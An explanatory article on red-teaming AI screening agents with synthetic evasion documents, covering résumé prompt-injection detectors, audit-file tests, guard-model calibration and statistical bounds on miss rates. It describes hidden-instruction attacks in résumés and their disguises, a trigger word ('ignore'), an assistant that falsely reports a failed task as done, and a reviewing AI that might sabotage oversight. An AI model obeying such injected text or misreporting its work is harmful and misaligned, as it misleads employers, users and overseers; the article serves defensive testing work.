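# Testing AI screening agents with synthetic evasion documents, and sending unfamiliar cases to human reviewers

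## What does a screening agent do, and why does it need these two safeguards?

A screening agent is an AI system that reads documents or conversations and clears, flags or refers each one, depending on whether it appears to break a rule. Hiring platforms use such systems on job applications, auditors can use them on contracts and ledgers, and they could one day help check compliance with restrictions on AI research. An agent can read every document, whereas human staff would only have time for a sample. However, some authors want to avoid detection and can tailor what they write to get past the agent.

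Two safeguards address this. Before deployment, the operator can red-team the agent, which means testing it as someone who wants it to fail would. The tester writes synthetic evasion documents, each containing a known violation worded to be hard to notice. After deployment, a trigger can compare every incoming document with the material the agent's developers used and send the least familiar ones to a human reviewer.

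### One résumé, from file to decision

A résumé-screening agent is usually a language model that compares a résumé with a job description and returns a score, a ranking or a verdict (*ResumeShield*, 2026). Some applicants try to sway the model with text that is in the file but invisible to a person looking at the page. The hiring platform hireEZ therefore runs two detectors for hidden text, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*.

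A résumé arrives as a PDF, and software extracts its text. Every later step depends on this extraction, because the extracted text can differ from the visible page. The cheaper detector then applies a set of visual rules to each piece of text. About 98% of résumés trigger none of the rules, and the detector clears them immediately. For the other 2%, a language model reads the suspicious excerpts and labels each one as deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. A single manipulation label flags the whole résumé. The process takes 1.35 seconds on average and costs about a hundredth of a cent. The more expensive detector gives the rendered pages and the extracted text to a model that handles both images and text, and instructs it to find anything that appears only in the extracted text.

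Many agents produce a number where these detectors produce a label. A guard model, for example, is a classifier that developers train on labelled safe and unsafe text, and it outputs a probability that new text is unsafe. The operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the agent acts. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, chose theirs by scoring harmless conversations of a familiar kind and placing the threshold *t* where only 1% of them scored higher:

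P(S(x) > t) = 0.01

Here S(x) is the score of a harmless, familiar conversation x. Their collection held 2,160 such conversations, so about 22 scored above the threshold. The same method can set a referral threshold, the score above which a document must go to a human.

Referral means passing a case to a human reviewer, and the hireEZ results suggest it would be worthwhile when one detector flags a résumé and another doesn't. Out of 62,029 résumés, both detectors flagged the same 517. The researchers checked 100 of those by hand and confirmed every one. The detectors disagreed on another 361, and of the 185 that the researchers checked, 101 (55%) contained a hidden attempt at manipulation. That rate is too low to justify rejecting an applicant but high enough to warrant human review.

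### What the numbers count

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 documents, of which 20 contain a violation. The figures below are invented, but the proportions are not outlandish.

| | Cleared | Flagged | Referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a violation | 5 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless | 931 | 19 | 30 | 980 |
| All documents | 936 | 31 | 33 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that contain a violation, here 2%. Recall is the share of real violations that the agent flags or refers, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags or refers, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

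Even with a false positive rate of only 5%, just 15 of the 64 documents the agent stopped contain a violation, so its precision (the share of stopped documents that contain one) is 23%. If prevalence fell to 0.2% and the other two rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 3%. Overall accuracy is even less helpful than the false positive rate, because an agent that cleared everything would be correct on 98% of these documents, while the agent in the table, which catches most of the violations, is correct on 94.6%.

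Real detectors have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One of them, DataSentinel, reached 87% recall but only 0.9% precision, so it flagged more than nine in ten of all the résumés. PromptArmor and PromptGuard had much higher precision, 58% and 46%, but recall of only 7% and 5%. They were built to find commands addressed to a model, and over 90% of the hidden text in real résumés was ordinary professional content such as lists of skills. The 100 positive cases were all ones that hireEZ's own two detectors had already caught, so the test is evidence of the general-purpose tools' weaknesses but doesn't measure the recall of hireEZ's detectors.

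Recall is very hard to measure on live documents, because someone would have to search the cleared documents for what the agent missed. The researchers read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no misses. But zero in 100 is statistically compatible with up to about 3% of the cleared résumés being misses. That would be some 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors flagged, so the pair's combined recall could lie anywhere from roughly 30% to 100%. The researchers treat their prevalence estimate as a lower bound. Synthetic evasion documents solve this problem, at least for the test set, because the tester knows where every violation is.

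### Error, novelty and evasion

Developers train and calibrate an agent on a set of documents, and the range of material those documents represent is called the training distribution. A document unlike that material is out-of-distribution, or OOD. We can use these terms to distinguish three failures that a single error rate would combine.

An honest error is a mistake that a screening agent makes on familiar material when nobody is trying to fool it. For instance, the cheaper hireEZ detector wrongly flagged watermark fragments and decorative text, and the more expensive one sometimes reported that visible text was hidden, mostly in long documents.

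A screening agent can be unreliable on an innocent document when its training data contained nothing similar. The document might be a résumé in a language missing from that data, or a contract for a type of transaction that did not exist last year. The agent may flag it for being unusual, or clear it only because it doesn't resemble a known violation. Either way the agent may be guessing, even if a person could easily judge the document correctly.

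The third failure comes from a document written to evade the agent. Its author chooses the wording based on a belief about how the agent works, but need not know much about it. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that automated screening is common but can neither see nor query the system. An evasive document also need not look strange. As plain text, a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills, so an unfamiliarity trigger that uses only text would have little evidence that the document is unusual. This is one reason to use the adversarial test as well as the trigger.

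It can also be hard to tell intent from a document. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an account of the résumé study for Duke University, Kingery (2026) reports that Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, cautioned that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text.

Ordinary accuracy tests mostly measure honest error. Testers usually hold back part of the labelled collection during training and score the agent on it afterwards. Since the held-back documents come from the same source as the rest, they contain little that is new, and the only evasions among them are ones that somebody has already spotted and labelled. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests how much such tests can overstate a system's accuracy. It compared guard models on 1,300 prompts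 from published collections and on 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. The new set is small and deliberately hard. The public prompts may also have leaked into the model's training data, which would be a further reason to distrust the higher score.

### Low confidence and unfamiliarity

A natural way to choose documents for human review is to take those on which the agent is least confident. Confidence is how strongly the score favours one answer over the other. A guard model that puts the chance of a violation at 0.51 has low confidence, and one that puts it at 0.01 has high confidence that the document is harmless. Familiarity, by contrast, is how close the document is to a reference set of ordinary documents chosen by the operator. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score rises as a document becomes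 less like that set. Feng and colleagues phrase the two as questions, "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?"

A model can answer the first question confidently even when the answer to the second is no. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. Given a picture of an airplane, it can still only answer "cat" or "dog", and if the picture contains some feature that separates dogs from cats, it may answer "dog" with high confidence. Its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes either animal from an airplane.

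They found the same thing in text. They tested a language model that sorts pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material. They then gave it pairs from two other collections, SNLI and QNLI. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted over 95% of the SNLI pairs and over 92% of the QNLI pairs. The model's confidence on SNLI may have been justified, since SNLI sets the same task, but in both cases confidence was almost useless for detecting that the material had come from somewhere else.

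A model can also have low confidence about familiar input. Li and colleagues showed that image classifiers have low confidence about photographs containing several objects, even when the photographs come from the training distribution. The equivalent for a screening agent would be a contract clause with borderline wording, which a lawyer should probably review even though the type of clause is thoroughly familiar.

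Feng and colleagues illustrate the more dangerous combination, high confidence about something unfamiliar, with an AI assistant that can operate other software. In the guard model's training data, these operations always succeed and the conversations are labeled safe. In the test case, the assistant tries to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, the operation fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model classifies the conversation as safe, while an OOD detector flags the error as absent from the training data. The example explains the idea well but makes the detector look more effective than it was in the team's own measurements, where adding one seldom caught this kind of deception.

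There is also evidence that confidence becomes less informative as material becomes less familiar. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) examined ten models trained to estimate how likely their own answers were to be right. On questions close to the training data, the estimates tracked true accuracy. On less familiar questions, they instead tracked how regularly a model gave the same answer when asked again, and a model can be consistently wrong. Guard models have a related problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident and were markedly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety rules. Those models are now two years old, so the finding is more a reason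 to test current products than a description of them.

*PairAudit* (2026), which deals with detectors in security and similar fields, notes that human review of the least certain cases is useful but can miss errors that a detector makes with high confidence. However, reviewers have limited time, so every unfamiliar document added to their queue displaces an uncertain one.

Unfamiliarity is hard to define. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as out-of-distribution for modern language models, because their training sets are vast and often undisclosed. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset. More simply, the operator of a screening agent can choose a reference set of ordinary documents from the current job and treat a document as unfamiliar if it is unlike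 those, whatever else the underlying model may have been trained on.

### Hiring, audit and restricted research

Hiring has the best data of these three settings. Zhang and colleagues ran the cheaper detector over 196,682 résumés and flagged 2,030, about 1%. In the dataset with the longer history, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Kingery reports that the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, but it grew with the volume of applications, and the rate declined slightly. Humans make the final screening decisions at hireEZ. The researchers chose on ethical grounds not to test whether the hidden text ever got anyone an interview, so that remains unknown.

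The public material on AI in financial audit is guidance and includes little about performance. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published an example of an AI tool that helps to identify potentially fraudulent journals, the entries that record transactions in a company's books. In March 2026 it added examples on generative and agentic AI. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the regulator's announcement, describes one in which a tool reviews contracts for revenue recognition testing, which checks whether a company has recorded its income correctly. The guidance leaves the choice of precautions to professional judgement, depending on the tool and its use. Evasion is a concern because anyone who enters a fraudulent journal has a strong reason to make it look routine.

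The third setting is hypothetical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict research contributing to frontier AI development. It argues that verification is easier because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to do such research. Article IX suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and whereabouts, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. The list is open-ended, but none of the listed methods uses AI.

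*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the draft treaty as its framework and lists 28 possible mechanisms, several of which amount to screening agents. One is an AI that would read all production and research code at high-risk organisations and flag possible restricted research. Ideally, it would report only the finding, so that human inspectors never see trade secrets. Automated classifiers might also speed up the review of papers before publication. Others would check what users type into AI models and what the models produce for signs of prohibited work.

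Scher acknowledges that inspectors would need proof that the code review took place whenever it should have, and that the reviewing AI was competent, resistant to jailbreaks and not sabotaging the process. Users or models could also disguise prohibited work to get it past a classifier. And no classifier can monitor a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The paper tests none of these mechanisms, but it rates automated code review and monitoring of model use as the best methods for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. It suggests protecting privacy by "only escalating to human review when needed", but gives no rule for when that would be.

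## How are synthetic evasion documents made and used?

A tester who wants to know what a screening agent misses can work in this order:

1. State the rule and what counts as a violation.
2. State what the evader knows and can change.
3. Write or generate documents with a known violation.
4. Pair each one with a harmless lookalike.
5. Have people confirm that the violation is still present.
6. Hold some families of documents back.
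7. Run the agent.
8. Report recall for each family, and false positives on the lookalikes.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, followed nearly all of these steps to test Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, on 2,332 artificial messages in English, Ukrainian and mixed Ukrainian. About half were harmful. A company working for the service's vendor paid for the study, but the vendor had no editorial control. Most of the scam messages were written to deceive a recipient rather than the software, so the test is easier than one built around deliberate evasion, but the method is the same.

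### The rule and the evader

Two messages about a scam can use almost the same words and need opposite labels. Under Tuzhykov's rule, a message counts as harmful if it comes from the perpetrator, if a victim describes ongoing harm, or if a third party reports an ongoing incident. A victim's account of a scam that has ended counts as harmless because no moderator needs to step in.

Without a written rule, the tester can't tell an agent's mistake from a difference of opinion. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models against written criteria that list when content is unsafe and when it is safe. Under one criterion, some models wrongly blocked requests that merely mentioned harmful procedures. According to the paper, blocking such requests may be reasonable on many real platforms, so the blocks count as errors only under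 that criterion.

The tester also has to decide what the evader can see and change. An evader who can submit many versions and see each verdict is much harder to stop than the applicant in the hireEZ study, who has to guess. Documents written in a single attempt will understate what an evader with that feedback can do. An applicant can change every word of a résumé but not the job description, and an employee might control an invoice but not the bank's statement. If the test documents include changes that the evader couldn't make, the agent may fail for reasons that don't matter in practice.

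### Violations and their lookalikes

Tuzhykov generated the messages with language models. Each request specified the kind of harm, the speaker's role, the channel (a text message or a game chat, for example), a persona, and whether the harm should be overt or subtle. This spreads the documents across the situations the tester cares about and gives each document the labels needed to break down the results later.

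The harmless documents are included to detect over-flagging, since an agent that flags everything has perfect recall. Over-flagging is a realistic worry. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), nearly all the models flagged over 90% of the posts in a set of moderated content. But when their instructions included a certain type of example, two of them also flagged 55% and 49% of a random sample of posts. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of that sample.

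Ordinary harmless documents would expose an agent that crude. Lookalikes test whether the agent has learned the rule or only the vocabulary that often appears in violations. *HateCheck* (2020), an early and influential test for hate speech detectors, creates each harmless case by making a minimal change to a hateful one, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". A detector that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will label both sentences the same way and get one of them wrong.

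Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, had a more systematic way of finding the vocabulary. Their subject was guard models that look for prompt injections, which are instructions slipped into a text to take control of the AI reading it. They ranked every word by how often it occurs in harmless prompts and again by how often it occurs in attacks, and took the difference:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b(w) is the rank of word w among the harmless prompts and R_m(w) is its rank among the attacks, with 1 as the most common word. A large difference between the ranks means that a word, such as "ignore", is much more typical of attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise cut the list to 113 trigger words. Another round of generation and human checking produced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three trigger words. Each of the four open-source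 guard models the researchers tested classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Newer guard models do much better on the same sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the false positive rate of the worst model it tested, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while the paper's own model had no false positives. Some of this progress may be because developers knew about NotInject, which has been public since 2024. An operator would do better to write lookalikes for its agent's own task, as *CAPTURE* (2025) did by placing trigger words in harmless requests about specific subjects such as films and stocks. For a résumé screener, a good lookalike might be the résumé of a security specialist who tests AI systems for prompt injection.

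In Tuzhykov's results, the false positive rate depended on the type of harmless document tested. The service wrongly flagged 10 of 171 lookalikes made by minimal edits (5.8%) and 8 of 624 legitimate messages on the same topics (1.3%). It flagged none of the other 358 harmless messages, which were warnings, accounts of past incidents and unrelated chat, so a test using only those would have given a false positive rate of zero.

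### Checking that the violation survived

Rewriting a document to hide a violation can remove the violation by accident. An agent that then clears the document is right, but the tester records a miss. An edit meant to remove the violation and produce a harmless lookalike may instead leave it in.

That second problem was severe in Tuzhykov's first batch. A separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled every message without seeing the intended label. It labelled 38 of the 71 minimal-edit lookalikes from Gemini 3.1 Pro as still harmful, compared with 4 of the 90 from Claude Opus 5.5. Tuzhykov tightened the instruction and regenerated them. If the originals had stayed in, a good agent would have appeared to raise false alarms on about half of them. Lookalikes from existing collections need checking too. *HateModerate* (2023) gathered the harmless examples most similar to hateful ones and found that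 about 3.6% of its harmless examples were actually hateful.

Tuzhykov then read every message where the model's answer differed from the label or was uncertain, along with some samples of the rest, and removed 68. Only two of these had the wrong label, while 43 were unrealistic and 22 were ambiguous. A wrong label on an English message from Claude or Gemini would probably have been missed if the model's answer matched it, because Tuzhykov read those messages only when the model flagged them. The check also relied on a single human reviewer.

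A single person checking synthetic data can be lenient. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to produce new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. For one type of edit, a member of the team accepted 87% of a sample as valid, while outside researchers accepted 65% of the edits they judged.

### Holding families back

A family is a group of documents that share an origin or technique, such as the same disguise, source collection or generating model. If developers tune an agent on some documents from a family and test it on others from that family, the score is inflated, as it is in an ordinary accuracy test, because the agent can succeed by recognising features the family shares. To measure how the agent handles an unfamiliar family, developers can keep whole families out of tuning and use them only for testing.

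*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives a precise version of the method for classifiers of malicious prompts. Given K datasets D_1 to D_K, the developers train the classifier K times, each time leaving one dataset out, and test it on the one they left out:

LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i)

Here f_{D∖D_i} is the classifier trained on everything except dataset D_i, Metric is the tester's chosen measure, such as recall, and LODO stands for "leave one dataset out". *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which detectors scored several points higher with ordinary random splits than with this method. An operator who buys a finished agent can't retrain it, but can still hold out some families while adjusting its instructions and thresholds.

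How much detection drops on a new family varies widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector for attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions, leaving out one of four attack families each time. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family, with no false positives. In Tuzhykov's test, most of the messages came from Claude and Gemini, and the service caught 94% and 90% of the harmful ones, respectively. It caught only 19 of the 28 harmful messages (68%) from a third model, Qwen 3.6 Plus.

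The sample had only 28 messages, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 82%. Tuzhykov didn't train the service either, so the gap may have more to do with how Qwen writes than with the service's training data. Still, the two results may plausibly mean that a held-out family is a hard test only if it differs from the others in a way that affects the agent's judgments. The four attack families may have had a lot in common.

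### Running the agent and reporting the result

Before the run, the tester has to decide what counts as catching a document. Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged when the service recommended acting on it. For English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless perfectly, but it recommended no action on 14% of the harmful ones. The fault was in the step from score to action, which is far easier to fix than a model that can't detect the problem. A tester who recorded only the final decisions would not have found this.

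One run may not be enough. Tuzhykov ran the whole set three times on the same version of the service, and 3.2% of the messages got a different decision at least once.

Overall recall depends on the mix of documents, which the tester chooses. The service caught 95% of messages from perpetrators, 90% of victims' accounts of ongoing harm, and only 64% of reports by third parties (Tuzhykov hadn't switched on the settings that the service offers for such reports). Overall recall was 91% because perpetrators wrote most of the harmful messages in the set. It would have been about 83% with equal numbers from the three groups. Reporting recall separately for each family avoids this problem and lets the operator see what to fix.

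The tester should also report false positives separately for lookalikes and for ordinary documents. When each lookalike is paired with a violation, a stricter measure is how often the agent classifies both correctly. Tuteliq Detect did this for 139 of 149 pairs.

### A worked example: hidden instructions in résumés

Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe a detector that they built at the job site Indeed for instructions hidden in résumés. They started with 737 instructions that real applicants had used and about 40 that they wrote themselves. GPT-4.1-mini expanded these into 10,000, in five categories:

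- blunt commands
- false claims of approval by someone in authority
- invented changes to the job's requirements
- appeals to sympathy
- instructions dressed up as computer code

Language models asked for thousands of variations tend to repeat themselves. To counter this, the researchers showed the model three randomly chosen originals for each batch of ten new instructions. They also had it estimate how likely each new instruction was, which pushes it towards less obvious wording. They then categorized 250 of the results without seeing the intended category, and matched it for 247.

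Next they took real résumés, stripped of personal details, and gave each a 50% chance of having an instruction inserted at a random position. They also disguised most of the instructions using methods from three broad classes: encoding the text, substituting characters or inserting extra ones. After they dropped the longest tenth of the résumés, 18,004 remained. They used 60% for training, 15% for testing during development and 25% for the final test.

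The detector has two stages. A small language model, with about 600 million parameters, checks every résumé in roughly 30 milliseconds. The researchers had trained it further on the synthetic résumés, which cost a dollar or two. They set its threshold low enough to catch 99% of the instructions in the final synthetic test, which also meant more false alarms. Résumés that it flags go to a larger model, GPT-5-mini in the main version, which confirms or dismisses the flag. Since only about 3.5% of harmless résumés reach the larger model, screening a million résumés costs about $14 in fees instead of $389. The larger model can't catch instructions in résumés that the small one has cleared, so the researchers recommend also sending it a random sample of those résumés.

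They tested this on the synthetic résumés and on 1,945 real ones, of which 168 contained hidden instructions:

| Detector | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real | Precision, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 35 suspicious phrases | 0.2% | 36.9% | 100% |
| Small model before further training | 2.1% | 1.8% | 33.3% |
| Small model after further training | 94.9% | 88.7% | 93.7% |
| Both stages together | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
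| GPT-5-mini alone | 99.0% | 98.8% | 96.0% |

(The third row uses the small model's default threshold, and both rows with GPT-5-mini use its low reasoning setting.)

The further training greatly improved the results, and the two stages together did nearly as well as GPT-5-mini alone. The precision figures are higher than an employer would see, because the researchers deliberately included far more manipulated résumés than an employer would normally receive. A language model picked out the suspicious résumés in the real set before any human looked at them, so the set probably lacks instructions that language models tend to miss. That would make the recall of every language model in the table look better than it is.

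According to the paper, the final synthetic test used disguises that were absent from training, but 13 of the 20 conditions in its breakdown of the results are disguises it also lists for training. The small model's average recall over all 20 is 94.9%, the same as its headline figure, so the headline figure apparently mixes familiar disguises with new ones. Its average recall over the six new disguises alone was about 83%. Four of the six closely resemble disguises in the training set, and the model caught 99% or more of those. The other two belong to a class that the training set didn't include, and the model caught 84% of one and 17% of the other. With the lower threshold, the complete system caught at least 84% of each of these two, but the researchers had chosen that threshold using the same synthetic résumés.

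The build also has no matched lookalikes. Its harmless half consists of ordinary résumés, so we can't tell from the false positive rate what would happen to the security specialist mentioned above. Including lookalikes would also have forced the researchers to decide how to treat borderline cases. GPT-5-mini did not flag a résumé containing the words "Just Hire Me". The researchers admit that such a phrase could be a sincere plea rather than a command to a machine, so whether this counts as a miss depends on the rule for such cases.

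### A worked example: errors in audit files

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) built a test for an AI system that searches for liabilities a company has failed to record, which is one part of a financial audit. Most of the team work for Reins AI, a company in this field. The test consists of 120 bundles of documents for fictional manufacturers. Each bundle has ten linked files, including invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements. Linked files matter because many accounting errors are visible only when one document disagrees with another.

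Twenty bundles are clean, and each of the other hundred has one injected error. There are five types of error: wrong totals, wrong unit prices, mismatched quantities, mismatched vendor details and dates out of sequence. Each type comes at four levels of difficulty, with five bundles per combination. Each bundle has a separate manifest file that lists the type of error, the documents and fields affected, and what a working system should detect. Independent checking software confirmed that every error was in the location its manifest listed and that the clean bundles had none.

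The researchers also ran a clean version of each of the hundred faulty bundles, bringing the total to 220 runs. Each clean version is about as close a lookalike as possible, because it differs from the faulty one only in the error.

The audit system found nothing. It was known to read every file as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents was known to receive no others to compare. The team deliberately chose an unfinished system to test whether software that monitors how a system processes its files could detect what the system missed. The monitoring software couldn't, since its alarms looked the same on faulty and clean bundles.

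The clean versions made this visible. One alarm went off in all 220 runs, about 46 times in each. It was reacting to the invoice defect and would have gone off whatever the files contained, but a tester who had run only the faulty bundles could have credited it with 100% recall. Clean documents help to find bugs in the test set. Another alarm, for example, went off in every run because the software that generated the bundles had counted hidden system files, which made it appear that the audit system had processed only ten of twenty files.

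Nobody designed the injected errors to evade the audit system, and the "very hard" ones are hard because the discrepancy is small. A person hiding a payment has a reason to make the surrounding documents agree, and can learn from the questions auditors asked last year. A system that passed this test would have shown it can find mistakes, but its recall against deliberate concealment could be much lower. To turn the bundles into evasion documents, the tester would have to go back to the second step and specify an evader, such as an employee who controls purchase orders and invoices but not bank records. People with audit experience could then try to conceal a given payment within those limits, and the tester could use the manifest as before.

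### Who should write the documents?

Generating text with models is far cheaper than paying people to write it. Gill and colleagues found that generation cost a fraction of what the original human-written tests had, but checking was still expensive. They assessed more than 1,300 generated questions and edits by hand while developing their prompts, then spent $1,744 on human answers to the ones they kept. Tuzhykov planned to include some human-written messages but didn't have time, which is probably a common problem.

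The evidence on variety is more mixed. Gill and colleagues note that human writers interpreted the guidelines in slightly different ways and sometimes added flair, while the generated items followed the instructions more closely. But people paid by the item also have a reason to reuse one pattern that works. A model will at least write to any combination of topic, role and language that the tester thinks to request.

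The clearest advantage of human-written test material is that it is harder. Gill and colleagues gave five models the human-written and generated versions of two tests. On the test of reasoning about quantities, every model scored between 17 and 24 points higher on the generated questions. On the other test, which concerns negation, the gap was smaller but the models ranked differently. GPT-4o came last on the human questions and first on the generated ones. An operator who used generated documents to choose between two agents could therefore pick the worse one. Reviewers who read the questions didn't notice the problem, and often preferred the generated ones. The generator was a 2024 model, and current models may write harder questions. But *RealMath-Eval* (2026) also found a substantial gap between how well AI judges assess real students' mathematical reasoning and how well they assess synthetic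 versions of it.

Synthetic documents aren't always easier to catch, however. In the résumé study, the list of phrases caught 37% of the real instructions and almost none of the synthetic ones. Disguises explain little of this, since the list caught only 3.5% of the synthetic instructions that had no disguise. Wording is a likelier reason, because the researchers compiled the list from phrases common in recruitment documents and told GPT-4.1-mini not to copy its examples directly. The small model, at its default threshold, had more trouble with the real instructions. It missed 19 of the 168 real cases, mostly short, undisguised sentences, unlike the longer and more formulaic ones that GPT-4.1-mini wrote for its training.

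Augey and colleagues used a mixed set. They started with real examples, used a model to generate more from them, and placed the results in real résumés. This provides much of the variety with little effort and keeps the surrounding text realistic. The generated instructions still had some patterns typical of the model. The model also wrote them without seeing the résumés they would go into, which the researchers want to change.

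The mixed set also did not reliably predict false positives on real résumés. The researchers trained two small models on it and set each one's threshold to catch 99% of the synthetic instructions. The model they ended up using had a false positive rate of 2.8% on synthetic résumés and 3.5% on real ones. The other model's rate was 11.4% on synthetic résumés and 67.2% on real ones. The researchers could discover this only because they had also labelled 1,945 real résumés by hand. An operator with a limited budget for human work should probably spend part of it on labelling real documents.

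## What does a good test result prove?

Suppose a screening agent catches every one of 300 synthetic evasion documents. Its measured miss rate, the share of violations it clears, is zero, but its true miss rate is almost certainly higher. An agent that misses one such document in 500 would still catch all 300 more than half the time. The tester can use a clean result to calculate how high the true miss rate could plausibly be.

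### The bound after a clean test

Let p be the agent's true miss rate on documents of this kind. If the documents are independent of each other, the chance that the agent catches all n of them is (1 − p)^n. A high miss rate makes a clean result very unlikely, so the tester can rule out every value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

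With n = 300, p is about 1% (0.0099). Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. A good shortcut is 3/n, known as the "rule of three". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The bound falls slowly as the test grows. A tester needs 299 clean results to get it below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. Kaur also calculates that a system that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. A test with some failures still gives an upper bound, which would be about 2.6% for three misses in 300.

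*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same formula for audits of software that detects AI-written text. According to the paper, the formula holds only if the tester finalizes the system and the number of documents before seeing any results, and doesn't reuse documents that helped to tune the system. An operator who patches the agent after each miss and reruns the same 300 documents until it passes does not get a 1% bound or any other.

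### When 300 documents count as ten

Now suppose the tester wrote 10 templates and had a model produce 30 variants of each. If the agent always treats the variants of a template alike, the 300 results provide only as much evidence as 10 separate tests. Putting n = 10 into the formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. An agent that misses a quarter of all such templates would pass this test about one time in eighteen.

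Most cases lie somewhere between these two extremes. Survey statisticians handle them with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of documents per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. ρ is 0 if the results for variants of one template are no more alike than those for unrelated documents, and 1 if the variants always get the same result. With m = 30 and ρ = 1, the effective sample is 300/30 = 10.

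Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for the bound when ρ is between 0 and 1, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which allows each template to have its own miss rate. At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 19. The formula then gives a bound of 14% and the beta-binomial model gives about 7%, both far above 1%.

In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the correlation averaged 0.9 across 30 models. The benchmark's more than 5,000 questions were therefore equivalent to about 130 independent ones, too few to separate the three leading models. Qiu (2026) measured the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by repeatedly drawing 100 school-level maths problems for a small language model. The model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems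 came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With only 10 templates, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about half the time.

But shared origins don't always matter this much. Qiu also looked at coding tasks from 12 software repositories, and for a typical system the repository explained only about 3% of the variation in results. So the tester has to measure the correlation. This can't be done from a clean test, because there are no misses to check for clustering. Qiu estimated it from other systems. On the coding tasks, results from 10 earlier systems predicted how much more a typical new system's score would vary, to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. An operator could do something similar by running an older or weaker agent on the same documents and checking whether its misses fall in the same few templates.

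### Documents the test never drew

The bound applies to the population the tester drew the documents from. If a model generated them, that population is all the documents the model would write under the same instructions.

A disguise might defeat the agent every time but make up only 0.1% of what the generating model writes. A test of 300 documents would contain no example of it 74% of the time. The agent could then pass, and the 1% bound on its failure rate would be correct for the model's documents. But if real evaders all used this disguise, the agent would miss every one of them. As Kaur points out, a clean result places no limit on failures in deployment unless the tester can justify an assumption linking the test documents to the real ones.

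Real evaders choose their methods, often by copying what they believe has worked for others, so they are not a random sample from the tester's population. Kingery quotes Tianlong Chen, who worked on the résumé study, on the TikTok and YouTube videos that teach applicants to hide text and the free templates that do it for them. Real evasion therefore also comes in clusters, and one popular template that gets past the agent could quickly raise the agent's miss rate.

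Evaders may also be able to try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^K, which is 63% for 100 attempts. The real figure would usually be lower because small changes to the same document are not independent attempts, but an evader's chance of success can still be much higher than the miss rate per document.

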